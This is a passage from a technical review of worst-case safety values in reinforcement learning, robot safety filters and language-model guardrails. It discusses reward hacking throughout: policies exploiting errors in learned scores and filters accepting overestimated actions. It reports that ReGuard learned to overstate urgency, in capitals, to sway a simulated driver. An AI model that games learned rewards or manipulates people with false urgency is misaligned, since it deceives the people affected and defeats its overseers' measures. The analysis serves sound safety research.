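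The disadvantage of using a failure probability is that a margin of −0.01 counts the same as one of −1. Ganai and colleagues therefore also learn a discounted sum of violations, which reflects their severity and frequency. They discount the failure probability too so that learning converges, which again makes distant failures look less likely than they are.

Ganai and colleagues prove convergence to a locally optimal policy for finite problems with runs of limited length. The proof assumes that some policy can meet the safety constraint wherever doing so is possible, and that the learned functions are smooth. It also requires four learning speeds, with the reward and cost estimates updated fastest, followed by the policy, the failure probability and finally the weight on the safety constraint. When the researchers sped up or slowed down the learning of the failure probability, task reward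 fell. Learning it too fast made it track the risk of the current policy rather than the safest one, and learning it too slowly could give the safety weight time to grow too large.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats safe arrival at a target in a similar way. A run scores $\beta^k$ if the agent arrives safely after $k$ steps, and 0 if it fails first or never arrives. The average score satisfies a Bellman equation with a unique solution, but the score depends on both the chance of safe arrival and how quickly the agent arrives.

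### Random choices in generated text

In text generation, the only randomness comes from the model's own sampling, but that is enough to cause the same problem because later steps are still random when the model writes the current one. If the first step scores 0.5 and the next is equally likely to score 0 or 1, the expected minimum is again 0.25.

A model that always picked the better continuation would score 0.5, and the order of averaging wouldn't matter. But training relies on sampling to discover better responses, and a KL penalty keeps even the best policy partly random. Assuming the worst random outcome wouldn't work either, because language models give almost every token some probability, so the worst possible continuation is nearly always terrible.

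The lowest score so far, $h$, is easier to handle in text than in robotics. If a fixed scorer rates each step from the text up to that point, the text already determines $h$, so in principle the state doesn't need to include it separately. But the scores aren't in the model's input, so the model would have to infer from the text that an earlier step scored badly. During training, developers could supply $h$ directly to the network that estimates values.

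### The exact policy gradient

Developers can also do without a value equation by sampling whole responses and recording the lowest step score $M$ of each. As long as the scores depend only on the text and not on the policy's parameters $\theta$, the gradient of the expected minimum is

$$\nabla \mathbb{E}[M] = \mathbb{E}\Big[ M \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \Big]$$

where $a_t$ is the whole of step $t$. Nothing here requires a derivative of the minimum or of the scorer, because $M$ is just a number attached to a finished response.

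A baseline makes this less noisy. Let $m_t$ be the lowest score before step $t$ and $F_t$ the lowest from step $t$ onward, so that $M = \min\{m_t, F_t\}$. The model's choice of step $t$ can't affect $m_t$. Subtracting $m_t$ therefore leaves the average gradient unchanged, for the same reason as with any baseline: the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ over all possible next steps is zero. The advantage of step $t$ becomes

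$$A_t = \min\{m_t, F_t\} - m_t = \min\{0, \; F_t - m_t\}$$

and the exact gradient is

$$\nabla \mathbb{E}[M] = \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sum_t \min\{0, \; F_t - m_t\} \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \Big]$$

The first step has no earlier score, so $m_1$ can be the highest possible score, here 1. For every later step, the advantage is the sum of the rewards that Nägele and colleagues would give from that step onward. A solution with a serious mistake in its third step gives these results:

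| Step | Score | Lowest before | Lowest from here on | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.7 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.7 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0 |

The first two steps share the penalty for the mistake in this response. If other responses with the same opening usually avoid the mistake, the average penalty for those steps will be much smaller.

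None of these advantages can be positive, but developers can subtract another baseline, the average advantage across continuations of the same text. Suppose half of the continuations after step 2 contain the mistake and the rest never score below 0.9. The average advantage at step 3 is −0.35, so subtracting it gives the bad continuations −0.35 and the good ones +0.35.

The model gets no credit for step 4's score of 0.95, so after a worse step it gains nothing from either exploiting the scorer or working carefully. If the lowest score is equally likely to fall on any of 100 steps, the last step has a nonzero advantage in only 1% of responses.

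Min-form credit, the basis of the PURE training method, uses $F_t$ itself and can favor a different continuation. Suppose the lowest score so far is 0.5. One continuation always has a lowest score of 0.5, while another has a lowest score of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The average of $F_t$ is 0.5 for the first and 0.6 for the second, so min-form credit favors the second, even though choosing it lowers the expected minimum of the whole response from 0.5 to 0.3. However, min-form credit also rewards good steps after a bad one.

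Using the exact gradient removes the error from averaging too early, but training still maximizes the learned scores. A single safe remark that scores 0.95 has an advantage of −0.05, while the first step of an honest solution whose minimum is 0.7 has an advantage of −0.3, so training would still favor the remark.

The baseline $m_t$ also requires a scorer that doesn't revise earlier scores after reading later steps. If the scorer does revise them, the choice of step $t$ can change $m_t$, and subtracting $m_t$ biases the gradient. In that case, developers could use $M$ as a single reward for the whole response, as in DeepSeek's group-based method. Subtracting the average reward of a group of 16 responses shrinks the expected gradient by one sixteenth, because each response contributes to its own baseline, but doesn't change the gradient's direction. Dividing by the group's standard deviation,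 as DeepSeek does, changes the weight of each response and prompt, so the result is no longer the exact gradient of the expected minimum.

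## Experiments in control and robotics

Most of the convergence proofs cover tables of values or a fixed policy, but robots learn with neural networks, so experiments have to show whether worst-case values work in practice. An experiment's relevance to reward hacking depends on where its margin comes from. A specified margin is a formula written by engineers, such as the distance to an obstacle, and can be exactly right in a simulator. A learned margin comes from a model trained on labeled examples and can be wrong in the same ways as any learned reward. Most experiments use specified margins, so they test whether worst-case values make a system safer when the margin is correct.

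### Recovering the worst-case value

For small problems, researchers can check a trained network against a grid calculation. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) did this in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* with a simulated car that had to steer around a round obstacle at constant speed. They trained a network with Fisac's discounted backup and gave it the car's exact position and the correct margin. The network wrongly marked about 5% of the unsafe states as safe. The learned policy avoided the obstacle from 246 of 250 starting points where the car could stay safe according to the grid calculation.

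The same backup does much worse on a humanoid robot. In Chen and colleagues' test on flat ground, it missed about half of the states that led to a fall. They also simulated walking over slopes and stairs and avoiding moving obstacles, and they threw balls at a real robot. The margins were formulas based on the robot's height and tilt, and also on distance and contact where there were obstacles. The table shows what share of the states leading to a failure each method marked as safe.

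| Test | One-step discounted backup | λ-reachability | Direct fit to recorded minimums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough ground, simulated | 59.7% | 6.5% | 2.7% |
| Moving obstacles, simulated | 60.5% | 6.1% | 2.1% |
| Thrown balls, real robot | 72.2% | 30.5% | 23.2% |

The last column is for a network that learned the lowest later margin in each recording directly, without a Bellman equation. It made the fewest errors of this kind, but it needs recordings long enough to include the failure. With the real robot and thrown balls, λ-reachability also gave earlier warnings than the one-step backup. On average, 74% of the time between the start of the recording and the failure still remained at its first warning, compared with 14% for the one-step backup.

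Because every method in this comparison estimates a minimum, the comparison can't show whether a minimum works better than a sum. The robot's walking policy also stayed fixed, so nothing in the experiment could learn to exploit the predictions.

### Safety combined with a goal

Sharpless and colleagues trained policies for tasks with two objectives in four simulated environments, including a hopping robot and an F-16 aircraft. Some tasks required the agent to reach a target and stay safe afterward, and others required it to reach two targets. The researchers compared their method with ten others, running each policy for 1,000 trajectories from new starting points. Their method came first or second on every task. Most of the other methods often achieved one objective, but few achieved both.

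Four of the ten baselines were reasonable competitors: constrained methods, which maximize a sum of rewards and add penalties for breaking a constraint. Three others were reachability methods for simpler problems, such as reaching one target, so they were at a disadvantage. The remaining three used temporal logic or several separate rewards.

The researchers also added random noise to the motion of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. When the runner had to reach a target and stay safe, their method's best success rate was 8% to 22% ahead of the next best method's until the noise became severe, when all the methods did equally badly. For each method, they plotted the best of three training runs, which shows what the method can achieve but not how reliably.

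### Reaching a goal at low cost

The strongest comparison with a tuned weighted sum comes from So and colleagues, whose method looks for the lowest-cost safe route to a goal. They tested it on six simulated tasks, including swinging up a pendulum and flying a drone through wind. Some baselines maximized a fixed weighted sum of goal rewards, safety penalties and energy costs, while others were constrained methods with a limit on total cost. The new method had up to 57% lower costs than the baselines and similar success rates, even when the baselines received extra reward for getting closer to the goal.

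Badly chosen weights could have explained this result, so the researchers ran a large grid search over the weights for PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. Their method achieved a better combination of cost and success than PPO did at any setting in the search. On the pendulum task, the method learned to swing back and forth to build up energy, which took longer but had a lower cost.

So and colleagues also prove, for a simple problem, that no choice of weights gives the best policy. A made-up example shows one way this can happen. Suppose reaching the goal earns a reward $R$, discounted at $\gamma = 0.99$ per step, and costs are not discounted.

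| Start | Route | Steps | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Slow | 100 | 2 | 0.37R − 2 |
| A | Fast | 10 | 10 | 0.90R − 10 |
| B | Only route | 100 | 10 | 0.37R − 10 |

From A, the agent chooses the lower-penalty route only if $R$ is below about 15. From B, it sets out only if $R$ is above about 27, because at lower values doing nothing gives a higher total reward. No single value of $R$ produces the right behavior from both starting points, but making the goal a requirement avoids the conflict.

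The advantage here therefore comes from requiring the agent to reach the goal safely, not from taking the minimum of every score. The method still adds up energy use, which it tracks as a budget.

Pan and colleagues extended this problem to random outcomes by adding 10% noise to the actions of a simulated hopper and HalfCheetah. Their method had lower costs and higher success rates than So's method, a fixed weighted sum and several constrained methods. Without noise and with equal training, it reached the goal safely in 78% of attempts on a navigation task, compared with 62% for So's method. On an aircraft task, it succeeded in 89% of attempts, compared with 74% for So's method.

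However, the test was difficult for the constrained baselines because Pan and colleagues set the cost limit to the average lowest cost the new method had achieved. A baseline that needed slightly more energy to reach the goal could meet this limit only by giving up on some attempts. The grid search by So is therefore better evidence against sums.

Pan and colleagues also varied the probability of success their method had to achieve. With a required probability of zero, the hopper barely moved, because standing still kept its cost low. Requirements between 0.1 and 0.7 produced high success rates at moderate cost. Above 0.7, the cost rose sharply and success improved only slightly.

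The hopper succeeded in 32% of attempts when the target score recorded only whether it had reached the target. A more detailed score raised this to 94%, because the policy could learn from attempts that fell short.

### Speed limits and diffusion policies

*Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) combines a worst-case safety value with a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into an action over several steps. Such a policy can represent distinct options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, where a simpler policy might average the two and hit the obstacle. In states that the safety value marks as safe, training favors high-reward actions that keep the robot safe. In other states, it favors actions that reduce the worst violation.

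The experiments tested the method on two simulated robots with speed limits, using five training runs per method. The cost is the number of steps per episode on which a robot exceeded its speed limit. CAL and ALGD are constrained methods that aim to keep the average cost at or below 25. RAC and RESPO, the latter from Ganai and colleagues, use reachability.

| Method | Swimmer reward | Swimmer cost | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah cost |
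|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAL | 31 | 27.9 | 2,631 | 28.3 |
| ALGD | 49 | 6.5 | 2,695 | 42.0 |
| RAC | 75 | 14.5 | 5,014 | 391.7 |
| RESPO | 37 | 8.4 | 2,323 | 8.4 |
| Li and colleagues | 45 | 0.5 | 2,754 | 0.0 |

The new method had the lowest cost on both tasks. Part of its lead over CAL and ALGD arose because their objectives did not reward reducing the cost below 25. Both still exceeded 25 on HalfCheetah, and CAL also exceeded it on Swimmer.

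Using a worst-case value doesn't guarantee safe behavior. In two of RAC's five runs on HalfCheetah, the agent broke the speed limit at almost every step. The diffusion policy may explain some of the difference between RAC and the new method. In a separate navigation task, Li and colleagues kept an ordinary constraint on expected cost, and a diffusion policy earned more reward at lower cost than a simpler policy.

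The method also did less well at predicting safety in one drone task, where the target path repeatedly came close to the altitude limits. It marked the fewest states as safe, and RESPO's predictions were more accurate while covering more states.

Even if the speed limit is correct, a policy could exploit errors in the safety value, which is estimated by a neural network. Li and colleagues prove that if the estimate is never off by more than $\varepsilon$, requiring a safety margin of $\varepsilon$ would keep unsafe states and actions out of the reward-seeking part of training. They set this margin to zero in their experiments and acknowledge that a bound on the error is hard to establish.

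In all of these experiments, the simulator or tracking equipment supplied measurements such as height, distance and speed. A trajectory whose minimum margin was positive was safe by the researchers' own definition. The results therefore can't show how a policy would behave if it could gain from a mistake in the margin.

### Learning what a failure looks like

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy introduced latent safety filters for failures that are easy to recognize but hard to write as a formula. For example, candy that has spilled is easy to see in a photograph, but it is much harder to calculate how close a soft, open bag is to spilling.

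The method begins with a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers called the latent state. The network also predicts how that state will change after each action. People label images as safe or failed, and a classifier learns to assign positive scores to safe latent states and negative scores to failed ones, which serve as the margin. The system then learns a safety value by applying Fisac's backup to trajectories that the world model simulates.

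The filter runs alongside another policy that performs the task. It predicts the state that the next proposed action would lead to and replaces the action if that state's safety value is too low. In the car experiment, the researchers limited imagined trajectories to 25 steps and started each one from a real observation. This kept the trajectories from drifting far into situations absent from the world model's training data.

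On the car task, a filter that used images did almost as well as the network with exact positions, keeping the car safe when it started from 240 of the 250 starting points. Leaving right turns out of the world model's data made the filter too cautious. It marked states as unsafe if the car had to turn right to escape, even though the car could make that turn.

In a harder task, a simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. The arm was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not to knock them over. The researchers first trained a policy on a sum of rewards for reaching and lifting the green block, with penalties for falling blocks and for some movements. Even after they tuned the weights, the policy sometimes knocked over a red block to lift the green one.

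They then added either their own filter or one based on an earlier method, SQRL. Both filters used the same world model and failure classifier. The simulator, rather than the classifier, recorded whether a block had fallen. Each row covers 50 attempts.

| Policy | Lifted safely | Knocked over a red block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned sum, no filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| With SQRL, looser threshold | 68% | 28% | 4% |
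| With SQRL, stricter threshold | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| With latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent safety filter had the best results, but the differences in safety are uncertain. The failure rates of 28% and 20% correspond to 14 and 10 failures, a gap that could easily arise by chance. The difference in completed lifts between the latent filter and the stricter version of SQRL is much too large to be due to chance. The researchers tested two thresholds for SQRL but only one for their own filter, so the table doesn't show how sensitive each method is to the threshold.

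This experiment comes close to testing how worst-case values handle a learned score, but it doesn't compare a minimum of that score with a sum. SQRL estimates the discounted probability of ever causing a failure, so failures after the first add nothing. The sum-trained policy had a separate reward for lifting, and the latent filter corrected its actions rather than replacing the policy.

None of these experiments trains one policy on the sum of a learned score over time and another on its minimum, then measures the true objective for both. In the block task, such a test could use the same classifier and world model for both policies and count real failures throughout training. If a policy knocked over more blocks while its learned score kept rising, that would be direct evidence of reward hacking. The test would also need to count completed lifts, because a policy could keep a high minimum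 by leaving the blocks alone.

### Candy bags on a real robot

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy next tried to stop a real robot arm from spilling Skittles when it picked up an open bag. They trained the world model on 1,300 recordings. The robot moved at random in 1,000 of them, and the others were 150 demonstrations with spills and 150 without. People labeled the images that showed a spill.

To create a policy that needed correcting, the researchers trained one on demonstrations in which the robot lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed from the inside so that no candy fell out. With an open bag, this policy spilled candy in 11 of 15 attempts and often lost most of the contents. With the filter, it spilled candy in four attempts, and in three of those it spilled a single Skittle. A more careful policy spilled one Skittle in 15 attempts both with and without the filter.

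All of the training recordings showed a red Skittles bag on a wooden table. The researchers replayed an unsafe lift with green and purple Skittles bags, and then with a red bag on a black cloth. The filter prevented a spill each time. When they used M&M's bags, it failed to prevent spills with the classic and peanut varieties. With the classic bag, the filter began to intervene before the candy fell, but too late to stop the spill.

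The M&M's bags were stiffer than the Skittles bags, and their contents had different weights. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy suspect that the system could recognize the new bags as similar but couldn't predict how they would move. If so, the failure could have happened even with a perfect classifier. When the world model predicts that all the candy will stay in the bag, the predicted minimum stays high even if a spill is coming.

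This is a different problem from reward hacking, because the replayed movement was fixed and couldn't adapt to the filter. It does show that the error bounds from earlier sections leave out a source of error, because they assume the agent's future states are known. A policy trained against this filter might learn to choose movements whose consequences the world model gets wrong.

### Margins that change too suddenly

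A classifier that labels failure states correctly can still make a poor margin. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) found that classifier scores tend to stay nearly constant across safe states and then drop sharply at a failure. For example, if the margin is 1 before a spill and −1 after it, the undiscounted safety value can only be 1 or −1, so a gentle lift and a risky one have the same value until a spill becomes unavoidable.

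This matters for filters that try to adjust a policy's actions gradually. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues use a control barrier function, which limits how quickly the safety value can fall. Their filter accepts an action if its safety value, minus a small allowance for errors, is at least a fixed fraction of the best available value. It then chooses an accepted action close to the one the original policy proposed. If all the values are nearly the same, the filter has little information for this choice.

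The paper gives a limit on how quickly the discounted safety value can change between nearby states:

$$L_V \le L_l \cdot \max\left\{1, \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma L_f}\right\}$$

Here $L_V$ and $L_l$ are the steepest slopes of the value and the margin, and $L_f$ is the most that one step can multiply the distance between two states. The result requires $\gamma L_f$ to be below 1. If a step never moves states further apart, the value is at most as steep as the margin, so a smooth margin guarantees a smooth value. The inequality doesn't prove that a steep margin always gives a steep value. The evidence that steep margins can produce steep values comes from the paper's calculations and experiments.

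The researchers penalized steep changes in the classifier's scores between safe and failed examples, without collecting new labels. On a simulated car task, this reduced the largest change in the margin from one step to the next by 86%, while classification accuracy stayed similar.

The next experiment used the bag of Skittles again, with 20 attempts from each of three starting positions. A switching filter replaced unsafe actions with those of a safety policy, while the barrier filters made smaller adjustments.

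| Filter | Margin | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | Smoothed | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier | Not smoothed | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier | Smoothed | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented every spill, so the smoother margin improved task completion rather than safety. With two of the filters, the robot stalled where it would otherwise have spilled, much as a language model can avoid mistakes by writing almost nothing. The smoothed barrier filter had enough information to guide the robot toward a safer grasp of the bag.

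Smoothing the margin wasn't enough by itself. In one version, the safety value was trained only on the safety policy's actions, which rarely included grasping or lifting. In a separate test with an unsafe lifting movement, this version behaved erratically and allowed spills in 20% of attempts. Adding training data from the original task policy largely solved the problem.

The likely reason is that the filter evaluates actions unlike those in the safety policy's data. It can compare about 7,600 actions in 10 milliseconds, so even rare overestimates may lead it to accept an unsafe one. This is similar to reward hacking, except that the filter finds the errors by searching over actions rather than by being trained.

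### Failure labels from language models

Each of these filters learned to prevent one kind of failure. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a single filter that takes a safety rule in ordinary language, such as an instruction to avoid certain objects. In simulated tasks that involved moving objects, wiping tables and stacking blocks, the filter reduced violations and partly transferred to rules it hadn't seen in training.

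A general filter also needs a general source of margins. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven vision-language models by showing them two camera views and a rule, then asking whether the robot had broken the rule. Developers could turn the answers into margins by assigning a fixed negative number to "failure" and a fixed positive number to "no failure". These margins would change abruptly, like the ones that made the barrier filter stall, unless developers trained a smoother model on the answers.

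Accuracy alone can also be a misleading measure of such a model. Tabbara and colleagues deliberately included so much unsafe behavior in their 5,000 simulated trajectories that 88.6% contain at least one violation. A model that reported a failure in every trajectory would be 88.6% accurate, but a filter that relied on it would never let the robot work.

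## Reachability values for language-model agents and text generation

A language model that manages a shopping cart or steers a car acts on the world through text. Most guardrails, the filters developers place around such a model, classify its text and block anything that looks harmful. Blocking doesn't help much when a car is already heading for an obstacle. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built a guardrail that replaces dangerous actions with safer ones, as the robot filters in the previous section do.

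### Tokens as actions

The guardrail, ReGuard, is a small language model, a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, that reads a text description of the situation. A language model gives every possible next token a number, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Normally only the differences between logits matter, so adding 5 to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Pandya and colleagues give the logits an absolute meaning by training each one as a Q-value, which is the lowest margin the agent will reach if it writes that token next and then acts as well as possible. A negative logit means that failure is unavoidable after that token.

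The margin describes the world rather than the text. In the driving task it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and in the shopping task it is the budget minus the cart total. It can change only when a complete action takes effect, which happens when the model writes its end token. Let $s$ be the state before the action, $s'$ the state after it, and $z'$ the text and observations that the model has at the next token. The training targets are

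$$\text{other tokens:} \quad Q = \min\big\{ l(s), \; \max_{a'} Q(z',a') \big\}$$

$$\text{end token:} \quad Q = (1-\gamma)\, l(s') + \gamma \min\big\{ l(s'), \; \max_{a'} Q(z',a') \big\}$$

The second line is Fisac's discounted backup, with $\gamma = 0.99$. The first line has no discount, so long and short sentences are discounted equally. If every token carried the discount, two 50-token sentences would take 100 steps, more than the 69 at which an inevitable failure began to look safe in the earlier example. Removing the discount from these tokens doesn't bring back the false solutions of the undiscounted backup, because text within an action only gets longer and has a maximum length, so any loop has to pass through a discounted end token.

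Llama's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, and optimizing a safety score over all of them would probably produce gibberish. The usual remedy, a KL penalty, would shift the Q-values, so their sign would lose its meaning. Pandya and colleagues instead restrict ReGuard to the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the original model's probability. This wasn't enough to keep whole sentences coherent, so for longer text they also add the original model's logits to a multiple of the safety values.

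Because the driving tasks have a finish line, the researchers use Hsu's discounted reach-avoid backup for them. During use, ReGuard allows another model's proposed action if the action's Q-value is positive and otherwise substitutes its own best action. It needs no access to the other model's weights, and the researchers used the same ReGuard to protect three Llama models of different sizes.

### Driving, shopping and giving advice

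In the first driving test, each method made all the decisions for a simulated car on a track with two obstacles. Every half second, it chose whether to go left, right or straight.

| Policy | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reach-avoid training with exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Language model trained to match that policy | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Language model trained on a judge's opinion | 44.4% | 55.6% |
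| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came close to the policy that had exact positions, using only text. The two GPT models had no training on the task and are now well behind the best available, so their scores are a weak guide to what current models could do. ReGuard's main weakness was overconfidence. It correctly approved 99% of the actions it could later recover from, but flagged only 56% of those it couldn't.

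The researchers then used ReGuard to protect other models and compared it with a monitor in the style of LlamaGuard, a widely used safety classifier, trained to predict whether the next action would cause a collision. The monitor had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation when it detected danger, and the cars reached the goal no more often than without it. Adding a good recovery policy hardly helped, because the warnings came too late. In the units given to the models, the car travels 5 meters per decision and has a turning radius of 12 meters, so it can move only about a meter sideways before the next decision. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models. This is evidence for looking several steps ahead, but not for the minimum in particular, because a discounted sum of crash penalties would also look ahead.

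The shopping test was much smaller. An agent could remove up to five items to bring a cart under $50, and ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts. GPT-4o did equally well, and the original 1B model succeeded with five. A minimum over time also suits this task poorly. A cart that starts at $68.50 has a margin of −18.50 before the agent acts, so its minimum margin is negative whatever the agent removes. The researchers instead measured success by the total at checkout.

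In the last scenario, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a simulated driver, played by another language model. ReGuard's prompt included the correct steering action, so the scenario tested whether it could persuade the driver. When ReGuard stepped in only at dangerous moments, the driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver who did the opposite of any advice that didn't sound urgent, the success rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. ReGuard learned to stress the danger and write the advice in capitals. The margin in this task counts only collisions and road edges, so a false claim of urgency isn't penalized if it gets the driver to turn.

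Pandya and colleagues trained ReGuard directly against its failure label, but the simulator calculated that label exactly, so there was no scoring error to exploit. Their two baselines trained with a language-model judge are more relevant to reward hacking, though neither used a minimum over time. The reward was the judge's logit for "yes" minus its logit for "no". A judge with access to the right action produced a policy with 81.9% success, while one that had to assess whether an action was safe without that information produced a policy with 44.4%. The gap shows how much a learned reward can reduce success, but not whether the policy exploited the judge or just learned little from it. Distinguishing the two would require tracking both the judge's score and the success rate during training.

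### Predicting offensive text

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies reachability to text generation. Its method, BRT-Align, represents a partly written response by the model's hidden state, the list of numbers inside the network at the latest token. Karnik and Bansal assume that the model always writes the most likely next token, so each state leads to only one next state. This is a simplification, because the next token also depends on stored information about all the earlier tokens.

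BRT-Align defines the margin as 0.5 minus the probability of offensive language according to an existing classifier. A second network uses Fisac's backup to learn the value of a hidden state, which is the lowest margin on the rest of the response. Because the backup doesn't take a maximum over actions, the value predicts what the model will write if nobody intervenes, and a negative value doesn't mean that offensive text is unavoidable. When the value falls to a threshold, BRT-Align tries random changes to the hidden state within a fixed radius and keeps the one that gives the highest value.

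Karnik and Bansal compared this with a simpler version that predicts only the classifier's score for the finished response. On Llama2-7b, the minimum version caught 98% of the responses that ended up offensive, compared with 96% for the simpler one. It also gave earlier warnings on all five models they tested. On gpt-oss-20b, it gave them after about 12 tokens rather than 29. But it raised more false alarms, flagging 25% of Llama2-7b's inoffensive responses compared with 16%, and a monitor that flags more text tends to flag it sooner.

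The next table shows how often steering produced a response that the classifier accepted for prompts where the model's normal response was offensive.

| Model | Better of two earlier methods | Steering on the final score | Steering on the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 33.4% | 84.7% | 84.8% |
| Llama2-7b | 48.4% | 70.6% | 73.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 38.0% | 66.5% | 69.4% |
| Falcon-7B | 29.9% | 28.6% | 54.0% |
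| gpt-oss-20b | 40.4% | 61.0% | 67.4% |

The minimum has a clear advantage over the final score only on Falcon-7B. The comparison also slightly favors the minimum, because Karnik and Bansal started training the minimum version from the finished weights of the final-score version. Across all prompts, including harmless ones, the improvements are smaller because most responses were already acceptable. The rate of acceptable responses rose from 92.0% to 96.8% for Qwen2-1.5B and from 98.1% to 98.3% for gpt-oss-20b.

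The same classifier supplied the training labels and measured the results, so a response that merely escaped the classifier would count the same as one that was less offensive. Steering also appears to have sometimes damaged the text. On the prompts that had drawn offensive responses, steering on the minimum produced responses less similar to their prompts than either earlier method did, for all five models. This similarity is a rough measure of coherence. One steered response asked the reader to imagine being in the shoes of "a 5000mm snowstorm". The changes to the hidden state could also be very large. For Qwen2-1.5B, the chosen radius was 100, while the largest hidden state had a length of 80. Karnik and Bansal never trained the language model against the classifier, but a search over changes of this size can reach states where the learned value is unreliable.

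*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) also steers hidden states, using the control barrier functions from the previous section. People or automated classifiers label whole responses, and every hidden state in an unsafe response is labeled unsafe. A classifier trained on these labels may therefore learn to anticipate an unsafe ending, but the method doesn't calculate a minimum over future states. It corrects each state as the model produces it, and its guarantees depend on the learned barrier matching what people mean by safe.

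### Filtering by expected safety

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the probability $V_t$ that the finished response will be safe if the original model continues from the text so far. This is an expected final reward rather than a minimum over time. The two would be equal if each partial response were labeled safe or unsafe and no later text could make up for an unsafe passage, because the final label would then also be the lowest.

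The filter samples a token from the original model and accepts it only if the resulting value is at least $c$. Suppose three possible tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. With $c = 0.5$, the filter excludes the third token and rescales the other two probabilities to 0.625 and 0.375. The average value rises from 0.65 to about 0.79. Einbinder and colleagues prove that the filtered distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the original of all distributions that exclude the low-value tokens.

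The main safety theorem states that at every point the filtered model can reach, its chance of finishing safely is at least as high as the original model's, and at least $c$ once the filter has accepted a token. The proof works backward from the end of the response and uses the fact that removing values below $c$ from an average of at least $c$ cannot lower it. The theorem assumes that the filter uses the true value of every token and that at least one token always passes.

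A second theorem limits how often the filter interferes with a response that would have been safe anyway. If $p$ is the original model's chance of answering a prompt safely, then for that prompt

$$\Pr(\text{some } V_t < c \mid \text{safe ending}) \;\le\; \frac{c}{1-c} \cdot \frac{1-p}{p}$$

For example, with $p = 0.9$ and $c = 0.2$, the limit is about 2.8%. Among responses that end safely, the odds of an unsafe ending stay constant on average as the text grows. Here they start at 1 to 9 and would have to rise 36-fold, to 4 to 1, before the value fell below 0.2. Ville's inequality limits the chance of such a rise to at most 1 in 36.

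This theorem also requires true values, but in practice a small network estimates them from the hidden state. Einbinder and colleagues restore the limit on interference by calibration. They take a set of safe responses, record the lowest estimated value in each, and set $c$ so that only a chosen share of those minimums fall below it. The limit then holds for any estimator, as long as new safe responses resemble the calibration set. Calibration does not restore the safety theorem, because a useless estimator could meet this limit without preventing any unsafe responses.

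In tests with Mistral-7B on three sets of prompts, the filter raised the share of harmless responses from 76–86% to 92.5–93.5%. The settings allowed it to disturb 45–85% of safe responses, depending on the prompts. The filter outperformed a rival method in 14 of 15 comparisons, most of which added random noise to the estimated values. But this noise was drawn afresh at each step, unlike the consistent errors that a policy can learn to exploit.

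The labels came from a language-model judge, Llama-3.1-8B, which also graded the results. Its labels matched the researchers' on 91.4% of a sample of 280 responses. According to the judge's labels, the filter occasionally made responses worse. When a user asked how to make a crack pipe, the original model's response discouraged the idea, while the filtered response described how people make one.

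### Why filtering exerts less pressure than training

Neither BRT-Align nor value-filtered decoding changes the language model's weights, so the model can't learn from one response how to get past the filter in the next. The formula for value-filtered decoding also shows how far a filter can shift a response's probability. If the accepted tokens hold a share $Z_t$ of the original probability at step $t$, a response becomes more likely by a factor of

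$$\frac{\pi_c(y)}{\pi(y)} = \prod_t \frac{1}{Z_t}$$

Suppose the filter removes 20% of the probability at three steps and nothing elsewhere. Any response that passes is then at most about twice as likely as before. If the original model writes some misleadingly high-scoring nonsense once in a million responses, the filtered model writes it at most twice in a million.

Training can favor high-scoring responses much more strongly than filtering can. Under the KL penalty described earlier, with $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy multiplies a response's likelihood relative to the others by about 22,000 if it scores one point higher. Each round of training also makes the exploit more common in the next round's samples, so the next round reinforces it again. A learned score that works well as a filter may therefore fail as a training reward, including when developers train a model on the minimum of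 its step rewards.

A strict filter can still exert a lot of pressure. Removing 10% of the probability at each of 200 tokens could make a response over a billion times as likely. When none of 40 sampled tokens passes, Einbinder and colleagues' software falls back to the one with the highest estimated value. This can make a token up to 40 times as likely, and the factors multiply if it happens repeatedly. At the strictest setting on one set of prompts, the fallback rate was about 70%. Limiting how often the filter interferes therefore also helps limit the gain from errors in the learned value.

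ReGuard is different because Pandya and colleagues trained it to maximize its own safety value. If they had used a learned margin instead of the simulator's, that training would have created the same incentive to exploit errors as any other reinforcement learning.

### A limit that holds for any agent

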